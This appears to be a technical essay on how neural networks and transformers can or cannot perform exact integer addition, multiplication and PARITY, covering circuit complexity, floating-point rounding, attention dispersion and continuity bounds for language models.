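The term for j is 1 if column j generates a carry and every column from j + 1 to i propagates it, and 0 otherwise. At most one term can be 1, because no column both generates and propagates. Digit i of the answer is tᵢ + cᵢ₋₁ − 10cᵢ, a weighted sum that the output layer can compute. For 100-digit numbers, this network has 5,550 units in two hidden layers, while the network with one layer per column has 10,200 units in 100 layers.

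Allowing larger digits also shortens the carry chains. A lecture at UMass Amherst uses base 2 with the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, so 37 can be written as 3213, or 3 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 3. The sum 37 + 37 is then 32210, which is 74. Each carry depends on only two columns, because the larger digits leave room to absorb the rest. Converting the result back to ordinary binary takes an ordinary addition, which brings back the long chains.

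A transformer is more restricted than a general circuit because it applies the same weights at every position. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that it can still add with a fixed number of layers. In their construction, the first block copies all the digits to the position where the model is about to write, the second computes every carry by look-ahead, and the third selects the next digit. The model writes the leading digit first, so for 9999 + 1 it must follow the carry through all four columns before writing anything. The width of this construction grows as n² for n-digit numbers. In a second construction, the width is also constant, but the number of bits in the stored values grows with the logarithm of the input length.

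One of the carry formulas that Feng and colleagues use has a small error. It lets a column pass on a carry when its digits add up to 8, which would make 15 + 75 equal 190. Their step-by-step carry rule correctly uses a threshold of 9, and using that threshold in the construction changes only a bias, so the theorem still holds.

### Why multiplication needs counting

Multiplication isn't in AC⁰, because a circuit that multiplies can also count ones, which AC⁰ circuits of polynomial size cannot do. To count the ones among the bits 1, 0 and 1, write them with zeros between them as 10001 and multiply by 10101. The product is 101020101, or 1 01 02 01 01 in blocks of two digits, and the middle block, 02, is the number of ones. Feng and colleagues use this idea to prove that fixed-depth transformers with a fixed number of bits per value cannot multiply unless their size grows faster than any polynomial.

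Circuits with majority gates, which can count, can multiply in constant depth. A product is a sum of shifted copies of one factor, so the circuit must add many numbers at once. For example, 100 numbers can each be split into two-digit blocks. The total for each block position is at most 100 × 99 = 9,900, so it has two lower digits and an overflow of at most two digits, which fits into the next block. The lower digits form one number and the overflows form another. Carry look-ahead then adds these two numbers in constant depth.

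Feng and colleagues use this to build a constant-depth transformer that multiplies n-digit numbers, with width on the order of n² and logarithmically growing precision. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows more generally that constant-depth transformers given extra blank tokens as working space recognize exactly the problems in TC⁰ for which a simple rule generates the circuits for all input lengths. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), the limit again depends on precision. It is AC⁰ at constant precision and TC⁰ at growing precision.

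Yuan and colleagues are right that TC⁰ is an upper limit for ordinary transformers that answer in one pass. But addition and multiplication are both in TC⁰, so this limit doesn't rule out either.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that does appear to require more than constant depth. The input is a list of n rearrangements from A₅, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects, and the answer is the result of applying them in order. When two numbers are added, a column whose digits sum to anything other than 9 determines the carry into the next column, regardless of the digits to its right. No comparable shortcut is known for A₅. He and colleagues put the best accuracy a constant-depth circuit can achieve on random lists at essentially 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

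This limit assumes that TC⁰ does not contain everything that circuits of two-input gates can do in logarithmic depth. Such circuits can solve the task by combining neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes a number of rounds proportional to log n. If the assumption were false, TC⁰ would contain the task too. Yuan and colleagues list as known only that TC⁰ is no stronger than such circuits, not that it is weaker.

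### One small network for numbers of any length

Networks built for a fixed number of digits can be exact, but only up to that length. To add numbers of any length, one can apply the same network repeatedly, moving from right to left. At each step, the network receives a pair of digits and the carry from the previous step. If s is the sum of these three inputs, three hidden units compute s, ReLU(s − 9) and ReLU(s − 10). The output layer uses these values to compute the digit to write and the next carry. After the last pair of digits, one more step with a pair of zeros outputs the remaining carry.

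This network adds numbers of any length exactly. The first carry is 0, and if the carry at any step is exactly 0 or 1, then s is a whole number from 0 to 19 and the next carry is also exactly 0 or 1. With the ramp from 9.25 to 9.75, the network tolerates an error of up to 0.25 in every column sum, even across a million digits.

| Network | Hidden layers for n digits | Units for n = 100 | Lengths covered |
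|---|---|---|---|
| One layer for each column | n | 10,200 | up to n digits |
| Look-ahead | 2 | 5,550 | up to n digits |
| One layer, applied n + 1 times | 1 | 3 | all |

In the universal approximation theorems, the choice of network can depend on the range of inputs, but here the same network works for every range. Larger inputs take more steps but don't require more units. No value inside the network exceeds 19, however large the numbers it adds.

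The same approach works for PARITY, the function that tests whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. *The Complexity of Some Problems* (Mix Barrington and Maciel, 2000) describes a machine that scans the string and stores only whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If q is the stored value and x is the next bit, the new stored value is ReLU(q + x) − 2ReLU(q + x − 1). Two ReLU units are therefore enough for strings of any length, although PARITY, unlike addition, is not in AC⁰.

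A language model repeats a computation in this way by writing intermediate results, since each token it writes becomes part of its next input. He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 group elements. The models that wrote the running product after every element solved lists of every length. When He and colleagues erased these intermediate results before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that wrote fewer steps than there were elements failed.

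A network that repeats the same step with a fixed-size memory cannot multiply two long numbers in this way. Suppose it has received all n digits of both numbers and written the lowest n digits of the product. It must then write the rest from memory alone. If the second number is 10ⁿ⁻¹, the rest is the first number without its last digit, which can be any of 10ⁿ⁻¹ values. The memory therefore needs at least 10ⁿ⁻¹ possible values, whereas the carry in addition has only two.

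A unit whose value can be any fraction can hold much more than a carry. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves, can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and rewrite symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. Bournez and colleagues recount that the networks' weights can all be fractions and their activation can be the ramp from 0 to 1 built earlier from two ReLU units.

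The simulation stores the tape in two numbers, one for each side of the machine's current position. Both numbers use the base-4 code with digits 1 and 3, and the network reads and removes symbols from them as it did bits. To add the digit 1 in front of a code y, it computes y/4 + 1/4. Bournez and colleagues show that ReLU layers with three units each can carry out every step. Since a Turing machine can do long multiplication, one fixed network, applied enough times, can multiply whole numbers of any length exactly.

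Bournez and colleagues go further and show that, for any fixed number of coordinates, one ReLU network with layers of at most 12 units can approximate every continuous function between 0 and 1 that has finitely many linear pieces and rational coefficients. The network's inputs are a point x, a description of the function and the tolerance ε = 2⁻ᵖ. The network is applied repeatedly, and only the number of repetitions depends on the function and the tolerance. This number grows at most polynomially with the time a Turing machine would need. If the coefficients are binary fractions, and the function turns binary fractions into binary fractions, the output is exact for every input with p binary places.

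This network relies on the two converters described earlier to handle real-number inputs, but integers given as digits don't need them because each digit can enter the code directly.

The simulation needs more precision as its strings get longer, since a string of 1,000 bits takes 2,000 binary places in the base-4 code. The adder with a single carry stores only whole numbers from 0 to 19, however long its inputs are.

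## Numbers stored in a fixed number of bits

The networks described so far compute with exact real numbers. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so a network has finitely many possible inputs, and the classical theorem's two conditions, a continuous target function and bounded inputs, hold automatically. The exact-fit result of 1989 gives zero error on a finite set of inputs, but its proof assumes exact additions and multiplications, and computers round the results of these operations.

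### Where whole numbers stop being exact

Most networks use floating-point numbers, or floats, which usually have the form

$$\pm\,1.a_1a_2\ldots a_p\times 2^e.$$

The binary number 1.a₁a₂…aₚ is the significand, and e is the exponent. The standard 32-bit format has p = 23 and uses 8 bits for the exponent and one for the sign. After each operation, the computer rounds the exact result to the nearest float. If two floats are equally near, it takes the one whose last significand bit is 0.

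In this format, neighboring floats are 1 apart just below 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 and 2 apart just above it. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 lies halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The computer breaks the tie by choosing the number whose last bit is 0, so it returns 16,777,216. The two ReLU units that add any two real numbers exactly in real arithmetic give the same wrong answer in this format.

| Format | p | Exponent bits | Whole numbers exact up to | Largest float |
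|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 52 | 11 | 9,007,199,254,740,992 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 32-bit | 23 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit | 10 | 5 | 2,048 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 8 | 256 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

In every format, adding 1 to the number in the fourth column leaves it unchanged. A counter that adds ones in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, therefore stops at 256. Multiplication is inexact for some smaller inputs. In the 32-bit format, a squaring unit returns 16,785,408 for 4,097², which is one too low.

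The network cannot receive many large whole numbers as magnitudes, because every 32-bit float above 16,777,216 is an even whole number. In exact arithmetic, the folding network with 24 folds gets the odd-even function wrong on every odd number above 16,777,216. The 32-bit format has no such numbers, so the network is right on every whole number that the format can hold.

### ReLU and step networks with rounding

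Rounding breaks some constructions that work for all integers in exact arithmetic. The ramp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 1 for every integer from 1 upward and 0 for all other integers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it returns 2 at x = 16,777,218, because x − 1 rounds down to 16,777,216. At the next float, 16,777,220, x − 1 rounds up to x and the ramp returns 0. From 33,554,432 onward it always returns 0.

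In *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern in a much steeper ramp with its threshold at 1. The ramp's output is correct from 1 up to 3, alternates between 0 and 2 from 3 to 5, and is 0 above 5. They fix this by adding a layer that first moves x close to the threshold, where rounding does not make the output wrong. For integers, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) is enough, because the inner unit outputs 0 for every x ≥ 1 and so the outer unit never subtracts one large number from another.

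With such repairs, Park and colleagues prove that floating-point networks can store any n input-output pairs. For inputs with d coordinates, a network of threshold units needs three layers, counting the output layer, and 6dn + 2n parameters. A ReLU network needs four layers. If the exponent can be any integer, it needs 20dn + 2n parameters. If the exponent has a fixed number of bits, it needs 20dn + 5n, and the inputs must be small enough to avoid overflow, which occurs when a result exceeds the largest float and becomes infinite.

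The network contains a detector for each stored input, which outputs 1 for that input and 0 for the others. The output layer multiplies each detector's output by the required answer for its input and adds the results. At most one term is nonzero, so the sum has no rounding error.

For a continuous target f on inputs between 0 and 1, the error at x is at most

$$|f(x)-\mathrm{round}(f(x))|+\varepsilon.$$

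The first term is unavoidable because the output has to be a float. The second can be made as small as desired, and it can be 0 if the exponent has a fixed number of bits, since there are then only finitely many inputs to store.

### Rounding can replace the activation function

In exact arithmetic, a network whose activation is the identity, σ(z) = z, can compute only weighted sums of its inputs plus a constant. Rounding removes this limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, the expression

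$$(x+2^{24})-2^{24}$$

turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 and 4. Subtracting the result from x gives 0 for even numbers and 1 or −1 for odd ones. The absolute value is therefore the odd-even function, for every whole number up to 16,777,216. Six ReLU units in three hidden layers can compute it, although in exact arithmetic the same network would output 0 for all of these numbers.

In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that for any target function, continuous or not, some floating-point network gives exactly the rounded target value at every float input between −1 and 1. The theorem covers the activation functions ReLU, GELU, the sigmoid and the identity. As a corollary, every floating-point program that always halts on finite inputs has an equivalent that uses only floating-point additions, multiplications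 and constants, with no loops or branches.

Interval analysis can also verify by computer that the networks of Hwang and colleagues are robust. It takes a range for each input and computes a range that must contain the output. For most networks this output range is too wide, but for these its ends are exactly the smallest and largest values of the rounded target. So if an ideal classifier gives one answer throughout a small neighborhood, some network gives the same answer there, and interval analysis can prove it. On CIFAR-10, an image classification benchmark, the best provably robust networks scored below 63% at the time, while ordinary networks scored above 99%. The theorem shows that this gap is not due to a limit on what networks can represent, but it does not provide a way to train better ones.

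Some activation functions meet the conditions of the classical theorem but fail with floats. Hwang and colleagues describe one that is constant across all finite floats and rises only beyond them. Real-valued weights could move an input into the rising part, but floating-point weights cannot, so no floating-point network with a hidden layer of this activation can distinguish 0 from the smallest positive float.

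Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, turn this into a general requirement. For any two different inputs, some choice of weights and bias must make a first-layer unit give different outputs, because later layers cannot separate two inputs if every first-layer unit gives the same output for both. The correctly rounded cosine fails this requirement in several formats, even though two cosine units compute the odd-even function for all whole numbers in exact arithmetic. Sine, ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid can represent every function on suitable sets of floats. This result holds for any fixed order of summation and allows for small errors in the software that computes the activation.

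### Evenly spaced numbers

Many deployed networks save memory and time by using fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced. *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2024) uses the numbers k/s, where s is a fixed scale and k is a whole number from −(2ᵖ − 1) to 2ᵖ − 1. Its networks round once after each layer's weighted sums and once after its activations. A result outside the range becomes the nearest endpoint.

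Their necessary condition concerns the last layer, which adds a bias b to a weighted sum of activation values and rounds the result. At least one choice of b must make every number in the format a possible result. Otherwise, no network with a hidden layer can represent a function that outputs all of these numbers.

The activation 5 × Hardtanh is universal in exact arithmetic but fails this test. Hardtanh is the ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1. With s = 1 and p = 3, the format contains the integers from −7 to 7. The activation's value is always 0 or 5, and the weights are integers, so the network can output only b plus a multiple of 5, or one of the end values, −7 and 7. With b = 0, the possible outputs are −7, −5, 0, 5 and 7. No value of b makes both 0 and 1 possible outputs, so the network cannot compute the odd-even function even on these fifteen integers.

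Park and colleagues also give a sufficient condition. It is the same as the necessary one for a large class of activations, including most that output 0 for some input. ReLU, GELU, the sigmoid and the identity meet the sufficient condition in every format with p ≥ 3. Networks with these activations can represent every function in the format even if all the weights are 1 or −1, as long as the biases are unrestricted. A network can get the effect of a larger weight by using several copies of the same unit.

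Such a network exists, but rounding the weights of a good real-valued network may not produce it. Park and colleagues construct a small ReLU network that outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1 and −1 when all its inputs are −1. Its weights include 1/(4s), which rounds to 0, and 1/(2s), which rounds to 1/s. After rounding, the network outputs −1 when all its inputs are 1 and 1 when they are all −1.

### Exact only within the format

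A network can match its target exactly under these theorems and still give the wrong sum, because the target is the rounded function. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so a network that returns 16,777,216 matches its target, although the true sum is 16,777,217. A longer format keeps sums exact up to larger integers, but it also needs a new network.

The general constructions also store answers instead of calculating them. There are a million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. To store their sums, the detectors of Park and colleagues would need 14 million parameters with threshold units or 45 million with ReLU units. Two ReLU units add the same numbers exactly, since no sum comes near 16,777,216. In the fixed-point construction, the bound on the number of parameters grows in proportion to

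$$2^{(p+1)d+2p}\,s^2d.$$

For two 8-bit inputs, with p = 7 and d = 2, the power of 2 alone is about a billion, although there are only 65,025 input pairs.

Digit inputs avoid the limit on size. The three-unit adder that moves from right to left stores nothing larger than 19, and bfloat16 represents all of the adder's values exactly, so the adder can add million-digit numbers in that format without error. Very short formats still fail. An 8-bit float with three bits after the point represents every whole number exactly only up to 16, so it rounds a column sum of 17 to 16, and the adder gives 16 as the answer to 9 + 8.

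### The order of additions

In exact arithmetic, addition is associative, which means that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, show that this fails for 32-bit floats:

$$(1+2^{24})-2^{24}=0,\qquad 1+(2^{24}-2^{24})=1.$$

In the first calculation, the 1 disappears before the subtraction. The six-unit network for the odd-even function depends on this loss, so software that simplified (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ to x would break it. Graphics processors often add terms in an order that depends on the hardware, so the same weights can give different results on different machines.

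The order of operations can change what can be proved about a recurrent network. A 2024 result by William Merrill and colleagues implies that recurrences without an activation function cannot simulate every finite-state machine. Nowak and colleagues point out that this result does not assume that the computer finishes each step before starting the next. They keep the steps in order and use, for example, integers that are capped at −127 and 127. Subtracting 127 and then adding it back leaves 5 unchanged but turns −5 into 0, because −132 becomes −127. The two steps therefore act as a ReLU, and the recurrence can simulate every finite-state machine.

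Some papers describe recurrent networks as equivalent to Turing machines and others as equivalent to finite-state machines because they assume different types of arithmetic. The Turing machine simulation stores a tape of any length in two fractions. A 64-bit float has 53 significant bits and the base-4 code uses two for each symbol, so each fraction can hold at most 26 symbols exactly. With any fixed number of bits, a recurrent network has finitely many states, too few to multiply numbers of every length.

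Nowak and colleagues study state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that includes the language model architecture Mamba. In the version they analyze, each component z of the state changes by the rule

$$z\leftarrow az+b,$$

where a and b depend on the current input. If a is never negative, floating-point models of this kind cannot compute PARITY for strings of every length, however many layers they have. Suppose the input is a long row of ones. In the first layer, a and b then stay the same, and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so z can only keep rising, keep falling or stay where it is. There are finitely many floats, so z eventually stops changing. The next layer then receives a constant input and stops changing too, and so on through the network. After that, the output is the same for odd and even numbers of ones.

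The same rule can compute the carries in addition. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more sets a = 0 and b = 1, a column with sum 9 sets a = 1 and b = 0, and any other column sets both to 0. The state is the carry, which is always exactly 0 or 1, so the calculation works for any number of columns even in an 8-bit format.

PARITY becomes possible if the state is an integer that wraps around, as in 8-bit arithmetic, where 255 + 1 = 0. Adding 1 to the state for each one in the string makes the state odd exactly when the number of ones is odd, because the wrap from 255 to 0 also goes from odd to even. Floats work too if a can be −1, since each one in the string can then flip the state between 1 and −1. But Nowak and colleagues prove that, with either kind of arithmetic, these models can test whether the number of ones is a multiple of k for strings of every length only if k is a power of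 2, which rules out testing for multiples of 10, for example.

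## What happens to a transformer's error as the input string grows

A recurrent network reads a string one token at a time and can keep an exact value, such as a carry, until the string ends. A transformer takes weighted averages over all the tokens at once, so each token's influence tends to shrink as the string grows. But in PARITY and integer addition, a single token can change the answer however long the string is.

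At a fixed length, the shrinking does no harm, and transformers have their own universal approximation theorem. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) prove it in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* for inputs of n tokens from a compact set, where each token is a list of d numbers. For every continuous function that turns such an input into n output vectors, and every ε > 0, some transformer approximates the function with an average error below ε. Two attention heads (units that each take one weighted average) and four hidden units per layer are enough. Attention alone ignores the order of the tokens, so the transformer adds a trainable vector to each token to mark its position.

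The proof resembles the staircase construction behind the classical theorem. Feedforward layers round the input to a corner of its grid cell. Attention layers then give each token a number that identifies the whole string around it, and further feedforward layers map that number to the output. With cells of width h, this takes on the order of n(1/h)^(dn) layers. For d = 1 and h = 0.1, that is about 10¹¹ layers for ten tokens and 2 × 10²¹ for twenty. Yun and colleagues show that the worst continuous functions need a parameter count of this order.

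The theorem allows a different transformer for each string length n, so it does not guarantee that one transformer works for every length. It also limits only the average error over a continuous region. The finitely many digit strings take up no volume in that region, so this limit does not restrict the error on them.

### Why attention spreads out

An attention head gives each token k a score eₖ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

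$$\alpha_k=\frac{\exp(e_k/\theta)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(e_l/\theta)}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The lower the temperature θ > 0, the more strongly the head favors high scores.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the weights must spread out as n grows. Suppose all scores lie between m and M. The numerator is then at most exp(M/θ), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/θ), so

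$$\alpha_k\le\frac1n\exp\!\Big(\frac{M-m}{\theta}\Big).$$

The attention scores in an ordinary transformer stay between fixed limits. A finite vocabulary gives finitely many possible input vectors, which form a compact set. Continuous feedforward layers map compact sets to compact sets, and a weighted average of vectors stays within their convex hull. None of these limits depends on the input length n. The classical theorem requires compactness for its approximation guarantee, but here compactness forces every attention weight toward zero as n grows.

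Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head on sets of at most 16 items to find the largest item and report one of its features. They also tried an adaptive temperature, which sharpens the trained network's attention weights when they are too spread out.

| Items | Accuracy | With adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
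| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The adaptive temperature helped only a little, partly because the wrong item sometimes got the highest score in large sets. It helped Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, more. That model learned to use the adaptive temperature during further training and improved on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks.

How soon the weights spread out depends on M − m, the spread of the scores. If one token's score exceeds all the others by g, and θ = 1, its weight is

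$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}.$$

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across heads was 5.69, which allows a single token a weight of at most 0.07 at that length. The largest was 14.78, which would allow a weight above 0.99 for up to about 26,000 tokens. In the larger Gemma 7B, the largest spread was 32.74, which would allow the same weight for more than a trillion tokens. The weights must spread out eventually, but for some heads this may happen only on strings far longer than any in use.

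When a transformer receives numbers as magnitudes, their attention scores have no fixed limits, so one large number can crowd out the rest. *SSA* (Naim, Bhar et al., 2025) describes transformers trained to decide whether every number in a list is positive, using numbers mostly between −3 and 3. When a list contained the number 70, almost all the attention weight went to it, and the other numbers did not affect the model's answer.

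### One flipped bit

Given a string of n bits, k of them ones, the simplest attention head gives every token the same weight and outputs k/n. Flipping one bit changes this output by 1/n. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that the change is still at most proportional to 1/n with more layers and uneven weights. If a transformer has softmax attention and no layer normalization (a rescaling step described below), changing one token other than the last changes the final output by at most C/n, where C depends on the weights but not on n.

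The change can reach the final position only directly from the flipped position or through the changes it causes at the other positions. After the first layer, the vector at the flipped position may have changed a lot, but every other position attends to it with a weight of order 1/n and so changes by only that order. In the next layer, the final position receives the one large change with a weight of order 1/n, and the n − 1 changes of order 1/n with weights that add up to at most 1. The total is again of order 1/n, and the same holds after any fixed number of layers.

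In PARITY, flipping any bit changes the correct answer. The score for "odd" minus the score for "even" must therefore be positive for one string and negative for the same string with one bit flipped. These two values differ by at most C/n, where n is the string's length and C is a constant, so the margin on every string is at most C/n. A transformer may still classify every string correctly, but its margin must shrink toward zero as the strings get longer.

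Hahn states this in terms of cross-entropy, which rises as the model gives the right answer less probability. On PARITY, the cross-entropy approaches chance level as n grows. Hahn also proves a stronger result for hard attention, in which each head reads only the token with the highest score. One can then fix a small share of the bits so that they capture every head's attention. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, so such a transformer gets PARITY wrong on long strings, whatever its margin.

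In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed softmax-attention transformers that recognize PARITY with perfect accuracy at every length, though their cross-entropy approaches 1 bit, the value for a coin toss, as the input string grows.

A transformer can always be right yet almost undecided, as the following example shows. The input has a marker at position 0 and n bits at positions 1 to n, for a total of N = n + 1 positions, and k of the bits are ones. Each position i receives the values i/N and 1/N and a label for whether i is odd or even.

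1. An attention head with equal weights gives every position the value k/N.
2. A bump built from three ReLU units, like the one used earlier for the odd-even function, outputs 1/N at position i = k and 0 everywhere else.
3. Another ReLU layer keeps the bump's sign if i is odd and reverses it if i is even.
4. A second head with equal weights averages the results over all positions.

The output is 1/N² if k is odd and −1/N² if k is even. For the bits 1, 0 and 1, N is 4 and k is 2, so the output is −1/16. With N = 1,000, the output is plus or minus one millionth. If the two answers' scores are the output and its negative, the right answer gets a probability of about 0.5000005.

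Layer normalization can enlarge these scores. It subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(y)=\frac{y-\mathrm{mean}(y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(y)+\varepsilon}}.$$

The two scores s and −s have mean 0 and variance s², so layer normalization with ε = 0 maps them to 1 and −1 for every positive s. It therefore acts as a threshold function with a jump at s = 0, and Hahn's bound no longer applies. Chiang and Cholak used this to make the cross-entropy independent of n.

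In practice, ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero, and it also removes the jump. With ε = 0.00001 and s = 10⁻⁶, the normalized score is only about 0.0003. Each layer normalization can magnify small differences by a factor of at most 1/√ε, or about 316 here, so the total magnification from a fixed number of these layers has a fixed limit.

### Why training has trouble with PARITY

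A transformer that computes PARITY exists, but Chiang and Cholak could not find one by training. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this using sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of bits whose individual flip changes the output. When outputs can take values other than 1 and −1, they use a quarter of the sum of the squared changes in output from flipping each bit. The average sensitivity is the mean sensitivity over all strings of length n.

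| Function | Output | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | whether the number of ones is odd | n |
| MAJORITY | whether more than half the bits are ones | about 0.8√n |
| FIRST | the first bit | 1 |
| MEAN | the average of the bits, coded as 1 and −1 | 1/n |

For strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for PARITY and about 8 for MAJORITY.

Their first theorem concerns what a sensitive function requires of the weights and of layer normalization. Let B be the product, over all layers, of the largest magnification that layer normalization produces for a given string. For a transformer with at most H heads per layer,

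$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}[B^2]\ \ge\ \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n}.$$

The average on the left is over all strings. C grows exponentially with the size of the attention weights. For PARITY, the right side grows like √(n/log n), which is about seven times as large for 10,000 bits as for 100, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification. For the other three functions, the right side does not grow.

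The second theorem relates a function's sensitivity to its input bits to a transformer's sensitivity to its weights. Suppose a transformer computes PARITY exactly, with outputs 1 and −1, and its weights are then shifted by a small random amount. However small the shift, the average squared change in the output is close to 1 or more once the strings are long enough, provided the layers are wide compared with the depth. For comparison, a network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of exactly 1. The theorem gives no lower limit on the change for functions whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than the string length n.

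A transformer therefore needs exact weights to compute PARITY at all lengths, just as the cosine unit needs exactly π to compute the odd-even function. If training ends only near those weights, the network works up to some length and then fails, even if the exact weights would work at every length. Solutions for long strings also occupy a very small region of the weight space, which makes them hard to find.

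Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on the four functions at fixed lengths from 4 to 30, with ten runs for each length. They added small random noise to the weights of the successful runs and measured how much the outputs changed. For PARITY, the change increased steadily with length. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly increased. In runs on PARITY with 25 bits, the error fell suddenly during training, and the network became much more sensitive to noise at the same time.

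Transformers show the same tendency on strings left out of their training data. Hahn and Rofin chose random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the transformers behaved like less sensitive functions than the original ones. This bias does not help with PARITY, which depends on every bit, but it may help with tasks in which most tokens have no effect on the answer.

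The theorems describe the limit of very long strings and do not give the length at which the transformer starts to fail. They also cover only transformers in which every position can attend to the whole string. Language models use causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

### Continuity in language models

Causal attention weakens the argument behind Hahn's bound, because positions near the start of the string have too few tokens to attend to for the weights to spread out. The second position averages over only two tokens, so changing the first token can greatly change the result there and at the next few positions. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves that this change cannot spread far enough to matter at the end of the string.

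The continuity theorem applies to transformers whose layers are continuous and whose position information stays in a compact set, as it does in the most common schemes. For every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 that works for prompts of every length. If two prompts of the same length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, the probability of each possible next token differs by at most ε between them.

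The proof tracks, from layer to layer, both the share of positions where the vectors differ noticeably and the difference at the last position. Positions near the start may change a lot, but they make up only a small share of a long prompt. At a later position, only a small share of the tokens it reads have changed, so the average it takes over them changes little. All vectors stay in a compact set, so uniform continuity gives bounds that do not depend on the prompt's length. Unlike Hahn's result, the theorem does not need a Lipschitz constant, but it gives no rate such as 1/n.

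In one test, Pasten and colleagues asked language models to continue a row of 190 zeros, then replaced some zeros with ones at random positions. Every model still continued with 0 in all 100 variants that had one replacement. With nine replacements, most models still did. This agrees with the theorem, although 0 is a reasonable continuation in all these cases.

In a more demanding test, the models had to decide whether a Python function contained a syntax error. Each of 100 functions had a correct and an incorrect version that differed by one token, for example with "for" in place of "=". Meta's Llama 3 8B changed its answer in only 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 never changed its answer. Two OpenAI models that write out their reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini, did much better but still failed in at least 20% of the pairs. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Continuity would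 produce such failures, but a model may also miss a syntax error for other reasons, and larger models of the same family missed fewer.

### An addition problem that turns on one digit

The continuity theorem has a direct consequence for addition. Consider two prompts with one token per digit:

- 499…9+0…01=
- 499…9+0…00=

In two addition problems, each number being added is a 4 or a 0 followed by m more digits. For m = 3, the problems are 4999 + 0001 = 5000 and 4999 + 0000 = 4999. Both prompts have 2m + 4 tokens and end in the same token, the equals sign, and they differ in only one position. But a model that writes the leading digit first must begin one answer with 5 and the other with 4.

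Suppose a transformer covered by the theorem always gives the right digit a probability at least γ higher than any other, for some fixed γ > 0. Let P be its probabilities after the first prompt and Q those after the second. Then P(5) ≥ P(4) + γ and Q(4) ≥ Q(5) + γ. Adding these and rearranging gives

$$[P(5)-Q(5)]+[Q(4)-P(4)]\ \ge\ 2\gamma,$$

so at least one of the two digits changes its probability by γ or more. But the continuity theorem, with ε = γ/2, limits every such change to γ/2 once 1/(2m + 4) is at most δ. For large enough m this is a contradiction. No single transformer of this kind can add numbers of every length with a fixed margin.

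The bound of one half for a single jump also has a version for probabilities. For long prompts, Q(4) is almost equal to P(4), so P(5) + Q(4) cannot be much above 1. If the model samples its first digit from these probabilities, its average chance of being right over the two prompts is therefore at most about one half.

A model that always picks the most probable digit could be right every time, as the PARITY transformer is. But the margin between its two highest scores would shrink toward zero, and a number format with few bits may round both to the same value. The result is also consistent with Feng and colleagues' constant-depth transformers, whose width or precision grows with the number of digits.

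### The same argument forbids reading one token

This argument rules out too much. Applied to two strings that differ only in their first bit, it implies that no transformer covered by the theorem can report the first bit of strings of every length with a fixed margin. Yet transformers easily learn this task, called FIRST, and find single tokens in long texts. Hahn and Rofin therefore conclude that bounds of order 1/n underestimate what transformers can do.

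The spread of the attention scores explains the difference. A head with a spread of 14.78 can read one token among 26,000 almost perfectly, although its weight on that token must approach zero as the input grows. Continuity rules out a fixed margin at all lengths, but it does not imply that a model will fail on sums of 20 or even 1,000 digits. The same limit applies to copying a digit, so it is not specific to carries.

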